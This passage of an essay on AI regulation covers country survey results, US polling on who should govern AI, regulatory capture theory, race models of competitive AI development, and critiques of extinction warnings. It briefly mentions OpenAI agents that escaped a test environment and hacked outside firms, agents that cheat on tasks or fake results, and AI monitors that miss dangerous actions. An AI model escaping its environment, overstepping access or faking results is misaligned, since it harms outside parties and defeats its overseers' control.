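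The averages hide large differences between countries. The table gives each preference in percentage points, with a minus sign where people preferred the opposite. "Unclear" marks differences that chance could explain.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over companies | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22 | 5 | 3 |
| Germany | 21 | 6 | 4 |
| United States | 17 | 3 | unclear |
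| South Africa | 14 | unclear | 7 |
| Brazil | 9 | −3 | 5 |
| India | unclear | unclear | 5 |
| China | unclear | 10 | −4 |

Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in Brazil and South Africa are more open to company rule-making because their states are less well equipped to govern complex technology. People there would then be judging their state's competence, though the experiment didn't test this. In most of the seven countries, people trust technology companies more than their government. The gap is especially large in India and South Africa, two of the three countries where people showed no clear preference for government rules or leaned against them. With only seven countries, this pattern is suggestive at best.

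Differences between individuals give better evidence. People with high trust in government preferred government rules more strongly than people with low trust. People with high trust in technology companies preferred government rules less strongly, but still leaned slightly towards them. Trust in government therefore helped to predict whom people wanted in charge of regulation, though it barely predicted whether they wanted regulation. Perceived risk mostly affected whether people chose safety over innovation and had less effect on who they wanted to write the rules. Lundgren and Tallberg made several of these trust comparisons and hadn't planned them in advance, so a new survey should check the result.

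In the same choice, people with high education, a high income and a professional or managerial job preferred government rules more strongly than people with none of these, by almost 9 points, and cared less about putting safety first. Most people who write AI policy probably belong to the first group, so their views may differ from the average citizen's.

American polls from 2026 show that support for companies or government depends heavily on whether the question is about primary responsibility for AI safety or the final say in a dispute. In Verasight's April poll, 43% of voters said companies should be primarily responsible for AI safety, while 28% chose government and 26% an independent body. In June, when Anthropic and the US government were in dispute over the safety of a new model, the firm surveyed 1,690 adults for *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). In that survey,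 49% wanted the government to have the final say in a dispute about safety, and 15% wanted AI companies to have it.

These results needn't conflict. "Responsible" can mean that companies have a duty to make their products safe, or that they should take the blame when something goes wrong. People can believe either and still want someone else to be able to overrule a company.

People can also want the government to decide without trusting it to decide well. In the June poll, 30% trusted the government more to judge whether a model is safe, 14% trusted Anthropic more, and more than half chose neither. Republicans preferred the government by 38% to 9%. Among all respondents, 9% thought AI companies' proposals for regulation were genuine attempts to protect the public, while 43% thought the companies had designed them mainly for their own benefit.

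Even so, 81% of respondents wanted the government to have the power to block a model "if it is found to pose a risk". In Pew's survey four months earlier, 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. If both figures hold for the same public, at least 48% of Americans want to give this power to a government they don't expect to regulate well. Some of them may distrust companies more. But the wording also makes the power easier to accept, because the risk has already been found. Ben worries that the regulator will miss real dangers and find imaginary ones, but he has no reason to object to blocking a model when the finding is correct, as it is in this question.

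Independent testing is popular too. In the same poll, 89% supported requiring outside reviews of the most powerful models, including 91% of Democrats and 87% of Republicans. The question didn't cover who would choose the reviewers or what would happen if a model failed.

Asking whether AI should be regulated is a poor way to find out whether trust matters, because there is little disagreement for trust to explain. In the April poll, 91% of voters wanted at least some regulation. Someone who wants a licensing agency and someone who wants only lawsuits after harm has occurred could both say yes. Disputes about SB 1047, pauses and outside auditors are about who should hold which power, and the limited evidence suggests that trust matters more there. A better test would describe the same danger to everyone, randomly vary the regulator's record, and ask whether that regulator should be able to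 ban a model.

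## Regulatory capture and the libertarian case against licensing

Ben, who gave the licensing agency only a 20% chance of being good, could defend his estimate with the economic theory of regulatory capture, which is much older than the AI debate. It says that an agency that decides who may enter an industry tends to end up protecting the companies already in it. For libertarians, the obvious AI example was the best-known call for a licence, which came from the head of a leading AI company.

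At a Senate subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked for specific reforms. Sam Altman proposed an agency that would license the development of AI systems above a set level of capability and could revoke licences, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* (2023). He also wanted tests before release, according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*. Gary Marcus, an academic who testified beside him, also wanted a regulator and compared it to the Food and Drug Administration. IBM's witness disagreed with both and asked for rules on particular uses of AI, the Associated Press (2023) reported.

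Samuel Crombie and Jack Nicastro gave a typical libertarian reply on the website Econlib. They argued that OpenAI could protect its profits by constantly innovating or by having the government reduce the number of competitors. The cost of computing already makes it hard to enter the market, and they thought regulatory capture would make entry "virtually impossible". They inferred Altman's motive from his company's incentives, which is a normal way to reason about an industry but provides only weak evidence of what one person intends.

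### Why an industry might want regulation

The economist George Stigler set out the main argument in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). A state can help an industry with subsidies, barriers to new competitors, limits on substitute products or fixed prices. Cash subsidies are less useful to an industry than they sound because they attract newcomers who want a share. Stigler's example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. A payment of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the refiners if they had not had to share it with everyone who then entered the business.

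Stigler therefore expected every industry with enough political power to try to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not let in any new major airlines since its creation in 1938. The number of federally licensed trucking firms fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to 16,000 in 1959, even though the industry was growing fast. He concluded that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

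Stigler's statistical evidence was weaker than this famous line suggests. He examined when American states began to license 11 occupations, expecting larger and more urban occupations to win licences earlier. More than half of his estimates could have been due to chance, and he admitted that the results were "not robust".

The theory also has to explain why voters put up with this. ProMarket (2021) traces Stigler's answer to Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which argues that people in a large group usually won't work for their common interest, because each gets the benefit whether they help or not. Small groups have less of this problem. Suppose an AI licence costs each of 100 million customers $10 a year and brings each of five companies $200 million. No customer will spend a week fighting the licence to save $10, but each company has good reason to spend millions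 defending it.

Olson thought single industries often get a tariff or tax loophole that few other people notice. But business as a whole, he wrote, had failed to stop progressive taxation and welfare laws, because it faces other organised groups on national questions. By this reasoning, AI companies would have more influence over the details of a safety test than over a widely publicised vote on whether to have an agency.

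In 1976 the economist Sam Peltzman extended Stigler's model to politicians who need support from consumers as well as producers, and so do not give the industry everything it wants. In later work, discussed in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he added that a rule can improve safety on balance and still favour big companies. Large drug firms can afford the FDA's required proof of safety and effectiveness far more easily than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 imposed high administrative costs, and many smaller banks left the market.

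### Bootleggers and Baptists

Few politicians would vote for a law whose only stated purpose was to protect OpenAI. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how a law that benefits particular businesses can pass with a different justification. Baptists support closing bars on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers support it because they sell more illegal alcohol when the bars are shut. The Baptists supply the public justification for the law both groups want.

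Yandle arrived at this after reviewing proposed federal regulations in the 1970s. He had assumed that regulators chose expensive rules because they didn't understand economics, but many understood it well, and some industry representatives feared he would get rid of the rules. Yandle decided that regulators were trying to avoid trouble for themselves, such as making a mistake, having to enforce a complicated rule or annoying a legislator. A licence for every model above a fixed amount of computing would suit such a regulator, because it is simple to apply and looks fair.

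A libertarian would call Marcus the Baptist and Altman the bootlegger in the 2023 hearing. The comparison explains how a coalition could form, but it doesn't show that the rule is bad, since a Sunday closing law might reduce drunkenness even if bootleggers like it. It also doesn't show who is a bootlegger, because an executive may sincerely fear the technology and also stand to profit from the rule.

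### How an AI licence could close the market

An agency would first need a technical standard for a safe model. One possible measure of capability, according to the law firm Pillsbury, is whether a model could help create new biological agents. The companies would know more than the agency about how to run such a test. The R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* says that lawmakers without expertise turn to the firms they want to regulate and end up with "guardrails that double as moats". A former congressional staffer interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* by Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) said that big companies like laws that copy what they already do, because they avoid new costs while their competitors have to catch up.

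The cost of compliance is another obstacle for new companies, and delay may matter more than fees. Stigler cites a finding that natural gas sold across state lines cost 5 to 6% more than gas sold within a state because of the administrative costs of federal review, including delay. A leading AI company can sell its current model while it waits for permission to release the next one, but a new company has to pay engineers and rent chips for months with nothing to sell.

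The agency would also need staff who understand frontier models, and many would come from the companies or later work for them. Wei and colleagues report that a top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer moved to Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. One interviewee expected the people who write the first AI rules to be "highly sought after" by industry.

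The agency then shuts out newcomers through ordinary caution, even without bribery. Everyone will know whom to blame if it approves a model that causes a disaster, but if it rejects a newcomer whose model would have been cheaper or safer, nobody will see that model. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore tend to favour familiar applicants with long safety records.

Regulatory capture can happen without officials thinking about their careers. James Kwak's *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) describes American bank regulators who seem to have believed that deregulation was good for the public. In 2003 one agency received more than 2,700 comments on its plans to override more state banking laws. Most of those that weren't form letters opposed the plans, but the agency kept their main part. Kwak thinks people tend to adopt the views of those they see as members of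 their own group, those with high status and those they know socially. He concedes that it is hard to prove the policies were clearly against the public interest as people understood it at the time.

### Partial capture

Stigler's critics think he overstated the extent of capture. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, distinguish between strong capture, which makes a regulation worse than no regulation, and weak capture, which makes it less useful but still worth having. They suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture is rare.

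They suppose that a regulation has benefits *B* and costs *K*, and that capture destroys an amount *C* of its value. If any net benefit is enough to justify the regulation, capture is strong when *C* is greater than *B* − *K*. In the earlier model with a 10% risk, a good licence prevents 5 units of damage and costs 1, so capture is strong only if it destroys more than 4 units.

That model had only two kinds of regulator, a good one and a useless one. If a captured agency still prevents 2 units of damage and does 1 unit of harm, Ben's result rises from −1.6 to +0.8 with only a 20% chance of a good agency, so he should support the licence. His opposition therefore depends on both how likely and how bad he expects capture to be.

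Carpenter and Moss also want better evidence before anyone alleges capture. An accuser should give a testable account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended the change and helped to cause it. Showing that an industry benefits isn't enough, because almost any rule benefits somebody. Altman's proposal shows what one company asked for, but by this standard it isn't a case of capture, because Congress never set up the agency.

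### What AI policy experts feared

Wei and colleagues carried out 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. They defined capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence, which includes rules that are too weak as well as rules that keep out competitors.

Most of the experts worried about weak rules or none at all. They gave examples such as exemptions for particular companies, duties that fall on the businesses using a model instead of its developer, and reliance on self-regulation. Some also feared that regulation would favour one public goal too heavily. Only three discussed using AI policy to affect competition, and two doubted that it mattered much yet. One said that AI developers hadn't made enough money from their products to be thinking about barriers to entry.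 The other thought the worry about entry "just simply doesn't apply" when a single training run costs billions of dollars.

The table shows the channels of influence that the experts named most often.

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies argue that regulation would make the United States lose an AI race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists and executives meet legislators at private meetings and dinners |
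| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund research centres and supply the computing that researchers need |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold details of their models and training data |

Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. Seven worried about the status of technical experts and executives, but none thought officials identified with the AI industry the way Kwak describes in finance.

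The numbers are a rough guide at best. The interviewers showed people a list of channels before asking which mattered, and they didn't approach anyone working for a developer of general-purpose models. The experts also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they might not agree on which outcomes are against the public interest. Still, if companies mainly wanted licensing in order to shut out competitors, more of these experts would probably have mentioned it.

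### Licensing compared with lighter rules

Stigler's best examples involve officials who decide who may enter a market. Requiring companies to publish test results doesn't give officials that power, and neither does letting courts award damages after an accident. Stigler's theory is therefore a much better argument against licensing than against AI regulation in general. Yandle objected to badly designed regulation as well as to regulation itself. He complained that regulators made petrochemical plants cut emissions by the same percentage at every smokestack, when a target for the whole plant would have achieved as much for less money.

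Good design might also protect a licensing agency from capture. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, list several defences, including court review, independent expert advice, and staff whose job is to argue against the agency's preferred view. They think an agency should be abolished only if its capture is strong and cannot be fixed.

A libertarian can answer that the safeguards depend on the same politicians as the agency. Stigler thought it was useless to preach to commissioners who favoured the railways, because they would change only if their political support changed. Yandle added that the groups who fought for a rule will fight to keep it, so full deregulation is rare. Congress eventually abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, but only after the board had kept new major airlines out for decades. The difficulty of repeal is a good reason to try transparency or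 liability rules first, since mistakes in them should be easier to undo. It is less useful as a guide if those rules turn out to be too weak.

### Companies that lobby against AI rules

Most big AI companies have been slow to ask for licensing, which casts some doubt on the claim that they want it to protect themselves. Wei and colleagues found that trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and that many companies were less supportive of rules in private than in public.

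OpenAI changed its requests too. In March 2025 it asked the White House for a voluntary partnership with the federal government and relief from state AI laws. Two months later, Altman warned another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would badly damage America's lead. Under the 2026 plan described earlier, OpenAI would still decide for itself whether to deploy a model.

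This counts against treating the 2023 testimony as proof of a plan to close the market. It fits better with what Moss and Carpenter call corrosive capture, in which companies weaken or remove rules. They think this is probably now much more common than lobbying for stricter rules. The two kinds of capture need different remedies. An agency that blocks competitors may need less power, while one that approves everything may need more money, better engineers and firmer legal duties.

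The best libertarian reply is that companies fight a law until they can no longer stop it, and then shape it. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that its supervision was almost entirely nominal and that the wise course was "to utilize it". Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter is evidence only of what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected. But it shows how an industry could resist regulation at first and later benefit from it.

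But if lobbying for a rule and lobbying against it both count as evidence of capture, as this reply implies, no behaviour could count against the theory. To make it testable, its supporters need to predict which details companies will seek once a binding law looks likely. They could predict, for example, that a company will seek provisions that cost its rivals more than itself. Critics made roughly this charge against Anthropic in autumn 2026.

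### Exempting small companies

Altman's proposed licence would have applied only above a certain level of capability, which should exempt most start-ups. Stigler's own evidence suggests that such exemptions can survive politically. Under the oil import scheme, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily oil use, while the largest received 3.8%. Stigler argued that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market.

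Exempting smaller developers would address much of the concern that licensing keeps out new entrants. Anyone who can pay for a billion-dollar training run can also afford lawyers and safety tests. If compliance cost $20 million, it would add 2% to the cost of that run.

But the competitors that matter most to OpenAI are the companies about to catch up with it, and they would need a licence just as they became a threat. Stigler expected regulators to slow the growth of new firms as well as block their entry. The threshold could also move. A fixed computing limit catches more companies as chips get cheaper, and a regulator who learns that small models can be dangerous will want to lower it. Large companies would lobby over every change. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that, in Europe, industry tried to raise the computing thresholds so that fewer models would count as advanced.

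A threshold therefore protects hobbyists and small businesses better than it protects competition at the frontier. Adjusting the threshold regularly and setting a deadline for each licensing decision would help, though a deadline also pressures the agency to approve models it hasn't finished checking.

### When the risk is very large

Somebody who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% has less reason to worry about high prices and missing competitors. In the earlier model, a good licence prevents 25 units of damage at that level of risk. A captured agency that was two-fifths as effective would still prevent 10 units, while the harm from a bad regulator and the running cost would together come to 3. Some people with this view might welcome a closed market, because fewer companies would need to agree to slow down.

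Corrosive capture is much harder to accept. If the agency approves every model that a favoured company submits, it prevents nothing, and the result is −3 at any level of risk.

The strongest libertarian argument here is that licensing could keep out the wrong companies. The largest developers train the most capable models, so they probably create most of the danger, and they are also best placed to influence the agency. Their licences could then make matters worse, because customers and legislators might stop worrying about a licensed model, and its developer could cite the licence as a defence in court. The agency would then be the kind of regulator that Ben opposes even at a 50% risk.

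The capture argument is strongest against a licence that relies on the companies' own tests and standards. It is weaker against a flat pause, because officials would have no approvals to hand out, although companies could still lobby over the pause's exemptions and end date. Someone who expects a catastrophe most needs to know whether a licensing agency would ever turn down a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

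## Market competition and decentralization as sources of safety

Doubts about regulators are a reason to oppose licensing, but they don't show that AI would be safe without it. Many opponents of licensing expect competition to provide that safety. In the earlier model, this belief lowers a person's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe without licensing, as it did for Ana. Some people hold it because they trust customers or learning from failure, some because they expect AI systems to restrain each other, and some mainly because they fear putting one group in charge.

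### Customers who avoid unsafe products

A company that buys an unreliable AI system loses money when the system fails, so developers have a reason to make reliable ones. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that safety concerns slow the adoption of AI in high-stakes fields. A hospital that refuses to buy a tool until it works better puts pressure on the developer, even if no government official is involved.

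Competition makes products safer only if buyers can tell a safe product from an unsafe one. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a case where hospitals couldn't. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Most buyers of AI know much less than hospitals, which employ experts and keep detailed records.

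Independent tests can help competition make AI safer. Suppose an outside tester reported that one company's AI agent cheats on 1% of its tasks and a rival's on 50%. A firm choosing an agent to write its software could compare them, and the rival would have a reason to improve. But a firm might already depend on the worse agent, and the R Street Institute reports that business users of large models complain about the cost of switching.

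Many of the worst dangers are also externalities, meaning harms to people outside a transaction. An agent that fakes its results hurts the firm that bought it, but a model that helps a terrorist make a virus hurts people who never bought it, and the terrorist may be satisfied with the product. So customers offer much better protection against unreliable AI than against dangerous AI, unless liability law or something else makes the developer pay for harm to outsiders.

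### Learning from failure

Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people, and that no planner could collect it all. Adam Thierer, now at the R Street Institute, applies a similar idea to new technology in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that people should normally be free to experiment without asking permission, and that society can deal with problems as they appear.

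This argument fits everyday use of AI fairly well. People try chatbots on tasks that no developer or official would have thought to test, and their complaints reveal faults. Even the case of the OpenAI agents that escaped a test environment and hacked outside firms could support the argument, because people noticed the failure and the company paused training.

However, Hayek was writing mainly about prices, which combine scattered knowledge into a number that everyone can act on. The price of a chatbot subscription contains almost no information about the chance that the next model will escape human control. Thierer also makes an exception when there is a compelling case that an invention will seriously harm society. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 50% could accept Thierer's rule and still want to restrict AI.

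In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, writes that one version of a technology has often caused a problem that the next version solved, as with air pollution. But he adds that this takes deliberate effort. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, and years of public concern about the climate helped make solar panels cheap. People also survived smog and ozone loss long enough to respond, whereas Buterin thinks a superintelligent AI that turned against humanity might leave no survivors to learn from the mistake.

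### AI systems that check one another

In Koçak and colleagues' reconstruction of Yann LeCun's argument from a podcast interview, everyone will have a personal AI assistant at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them. The assistant will block such attempts the way a spam filter blocks junk email. LeCun also expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry so quickly that no developer keeps a decisive lead.

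The investor Marc Andreessen makes a related argument in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), which urges governments and companies to use AI to defend against threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. He rejects the idea that AI could decide to kill people, so his plan is mainly to stop human criminals. LeCun's argument is more useful to people who think AI systems themselves might go wrong.

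AI systems are a better check on one another when they make different mistakes. Suppose five AI monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss one dangerous action in 100,000. If they make identical mistakes, all five will miss the same 10%. Developers train their models on similar data with similar methods, so the true figure is probably somewhere in between.

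Having more developers also creates more chances for something to go wrong. If each of ten developers has an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster that nobody can stop, the chance of at least one disaster is about 40%, even if none of them is reckless. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even responsible developers are likely to disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious one may decide for everyone. LeCun's argument therefore depends on defenders being able to stop most attacks after they begin. A spam filter can miss an occasional bad email without much harm, but missing one engineered pandemic could be catastrophic.

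### Dispersed power as protection against tyranny

Buterin's main argument is political. Even a despot used to need officials to watch people and soldiers to obey orders. Buterin fears that with AI surveillance and robot armies, a 500-person elite or even a five-person board could control a whole country, perhaps permanently. He objects to plans that give a small group "extreme and opaque power" in the hope that it will behave well. He asked people on three social platforms whether they would rather see a dangerous technology monopolised or delayed for ten years, and large majorities chose delay, whoever would hold the monopoly.

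Buterin's alternative, d/acc, stands for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. People would speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as air filters, quickly developed vaccines and secure software, and would avoid giving a central authority control of them. His example is Switzerland, whose mountains helped it survive without a strong central government.

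In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin argues that decentralization isn't enough without defence. Where attack is easier than defence, he argues, the result is either constant danger of catastrophe or a protector who stays in charge permanently. He also doesn't expect the profit motive to choose the right technologies. In his own work on funding public projects, he found that decentralized groups are bad at agreeing on what to penalise.

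Buterin thinks the best objection to his plan is that defences might take decades to build while superintelligence might be only a few years away. He would use liability first and, if that proved too weak, build the means for a "soft pause" that would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, signed a weekly approval. The signatures would cover every chip or none, so the signatories couldn't shut down only their critics. This is a much stronger power than a licence, but it leaves officials far less room for favouritism. Francis (2026) reported in *Crypto Bubble Check* that in November 2026 Buterin backed a slowdown in the race to build datacentres.

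### How competition can reduce safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known argument against relying on competition, using a mathematical model in which several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety is 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

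A team gets 1 for winning safely, 0 for a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster, while at *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins.

Suppose *µ* and *e* are both 1, and nobody knows anybody's capability, including their own. Two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5. If one of them cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning is worth 0.5, because half of wins end in disaster, so the team gains 0.005. But it already had a 50% chance of winning, and those wins are now 0.01 more likely to end in disaster, so it also loses 0.005. The gain and the loss cancel out, so neither team wants to change.

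With five teams, each has only a 20% chance of winning, so it loses 0.002 from the same cut instead of 0.005. The teams therefore keep cutting safety until it falls to 0.2, which raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 80%.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team can be only as careful as its lead allows. A team that is 0.3 ahead can choose a safety level of 0.3 and still win. The average lead is a third with two teams but only a sixth with five, because the runner-up is usually closer when there are more teams. Knowing each other's capabilities makes a race safer when there is a clear leader, but it makes close races more dangerous and increases the danger on average.

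| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Disaster risk when nobody knows any capabilities | Disaster risk when everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

Armstrong and his co-authors found one exception to the rule that more teams mean more risk. Extra teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more for winning than cutting corners on safety. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

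Competitors could reduce enmity by contract, without a regulator. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models a promise that the winner will donate part of its profits to good causes. If the winner gives away half, and every team values the donations as much as its own success, enmity falls from 1 to 0.5. With two teams that know each other's strength, this cuts the risk from 67% to 42%. But the teams would have to trust the winner to pay, and Bova and his colleagues concede that the winner might be powerful enough to disrupt any lawsuit.

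The race model leaves out most of what market supporters rely on. It has no customers and no small failures to learn from, all extra safety slows development, and only the winner's precautions matter. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses a different race model that includes customers. Developers share a market in proportion to their speed, but one that skips precautions may be found out and sell nothing in that round. If skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, it gets 60% of the market against a careful rival instead of half. Skipping them therefore raises its expected sales whenever the chance of exposure is below about 17%. A prize for finishing first would make skipping them worthwhile at higher chances of exposure too.

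### Newer evidence on racing

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models today's companies racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A company that puts more computing power into research arrives sooner and is more likely to win a commercial prize, but it leaves less time for safety research.

| Situation | Length of the period in months | Chance of catastrophe |
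|---|---|---|
| Four or five companies race | 15 | 81% |
| Three companies race | 18 | 75% |
| Two companies race | 28 | 53% |
| Three companies race, but each counts all the danger from its own research | 37 | 33% |
| Three companies compete, but speed doesn't help to win the prize | 55 | 12% |
| Three companies follow a common rule | 69 | 6% |

Gan took the 75% from a published scenario, so the table is useful for seeing how competition might change the risk, but not for estimating how large the risk is. The fourth row matters most for the market argument. Three equal companies each consider only a third of the danger they create, because the rest threatens their rivals' businesses. Even if each considered all of it, the risk would still be 33%, because each would still gain from being first.

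The model also has an unexpected result that favours decentralization. If every company published its research at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Armstrong and his co-authors found that knowing a rival's strength can make a race worse, but here the rivals share the research itself. In practice, companies would publish late or keep some work secret. Gan also considers only loss of control, not criminals who might use what the companies publish.

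Gan assumed how hard the companies race and then calculated the reward for speed that would explain it, so the model isn't evidence that they race this hard. The model also depends on safety research making real progress during a delay. Without that progress, even companies under a common rule would have no reason to slow down.

Fear of disaster can sometimes slow a race even without a regulator. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that can change speed at any time. The companies can keep racing indefinitely when the danger is low, but when it is high, slowing down together is stable and racing is not. Gan notes that hidden capabilities make a joint slowdown harder to sustain in this model, which is almost the opposite of what Armstrong and his co-authors found about information. The results probably differ because teams in Armstrong's model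 choose their safety level once, while companies in Fudenberg and Koh's can watch each other and respond.

An experiment gives some reason to doubt that people respond sensibly to danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people who repeatedly chose between safe moves and unsafe ones that were 1.5 times as fast. Unsafe moves raised a player's own risk of a setback after winning or drawing, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The main analysis covered 338 people. They often chose unsafe moves even when the maximum was 90%, and the rate was not significantly lower than when it was 60%. They were more likely to choose an unsafe move after their opponent had chosen one, and when they were falling behind.

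In this game all the harm fell on the person who took the risk, which should have been a good case for leaving people to decide for themselves. But executives have lawyers and months to think, unlike players in a short online-style game, and the findings about opponents and falling behind came from unplanned analyses.

### Resilience with stronger institutions

People can support dispersed AI without having a low opinion of government. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want to build resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, instead of relying mainly on keeping AI in a few hands or making each model safe. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their earlier essay that concentration has its own dangers, because a flaw in one dominant model would affect everything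 built on it.

Libertarians could agree with much of this. But Kapoor and his co-authors describe institutions as an important source of stability and want to reform them rather than remove them. If AI finds new drugs faster than clinical trials can test them, for example, they would look for ways to speed up testing. Resilience also needs public institutions because markets tend to supply too little of it. A company that improves its building's ventilation pays the full cost, even though the improvement helps slow a pandemic for everybody.

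The resilience argument depends on society having enough time to adapt. Kapoor and his colleagues expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit how fast AI transforms society, and in their first tests AI agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research. If AI begins to automate that research, dangerous abilities might arrive before hospitals, software and laws are ready for them. Kapoor and his colleagues accept that slowing AI can provide useful time to prepare, so they could support a temporary slowdown without giving up their main view.

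### Beliefs that would undo faith in markets

Irreversible harm is the biggest problem for the market arguments. After a failure that ends humanity, nobody can learn from the mistake or switch to a competitor. Someone who comes to believe that humanity probably couldn't recover from the first serious loss of control should stop relying on trial and error, even if they still expect competition to make chatbots more accurate.

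The belief that attack will stay easier than defence would particularly undermine LeCun's argument. It would also be a problem for Buterin, although he could still fear a central authority just as much.

Evidence that AI often fails needn't change a market supporter's mind, because markets are supposed to correct failures that people notice, survive and can trace to a product. A low opinion of AI executives needn't either, because competition is meant to work even when companies are selfish. A higher estimate of the danger can strengthen the case for decentralization if the danger people fear is a dictatorship that uses AI.

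A sudden lead for one developer would remove the rivals that are supposed to keep it in check. In the race model, however, a long lead allows the winner to be careful. "Plan C", which the blogger Scott Alexander has discussed, is based on this reasoning. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) describes it as a plan for safety-minded companies to get ahead of less trusted ones and then push for a worldwide halt. Buterin replied that a closed race would concentrate power and make even the careful companies distrust each other. He would prefer open models, widely shared defences and international oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company*. Two people who expect the same company to take the same lead could therefore disagree about whether to protect that lead or end it, because only one of them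 trusts the company.

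## Progressive distrust of AI companies and of extinction warnings

Buterin doesn't want AI companies to hold too much power, but he shares their fear of the technology. Many progressive critics distrust both the companies and the fear. They think companies gain from describing their products as world-ending, whether or not the executives believe it.

### How a company can gain from warning about its own product

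One thing AI companies gain from extinction warnings is advertising. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that insiders who warn of extinction mean that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. A frightening forecast may impress customers in a way that calling a drug poisonous would not, because software that could destroy humanity could presumably also do ordinary work such as running a call centre. *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) makes much the same point to business readers.

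Talk of extinction can also draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing. In 2023, the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, listed scams, discrimination, loss of privacy and false chatbot answers among the near-term harms. Aronoff (2026), in *Sam Altman’s Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, adds that chief executives benefit when people discuss their opinions and moral character instead of regulating their companies.

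Someone who calls a technology uniquely dangerous seems like a person to consult about it. After the Senate held nine "insight forums" on AI, Kak and Myers West, who lead AI Now, called them a stalling tactic that had diverted momentum for regulation into a closed, industry-dominated process.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, takes a similar view of the industry. Duran (2026) introduces an interview with her, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, by asking whether the apocalyptic story is a marketing scheme to seize natural resources and consolidate power. Gebru criticises the cult-like behaviour of technology executives and the environmental harm caused by datacentres, which she thinks aren't really necessary.

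The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna object to the belief behind the warnings. In *The AI Con*, they call people who fear AI and people who promote it "two sides of the same coin", because both groups think AI's development is inevitable and will produce something autonomous and powerful. Bender (2026) goes further in *Artificial Intelligence* and argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Bender traces it to a 1956 summer project whose organisers needed one label for several unrelated problems, partly to appeal to a funder.

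Bender and Hanna reject extinction warnings both because they distrust AI companies and because they view the technology differently. Even if they trusted Altman completely, they would probably think he was sincere but mistaken.

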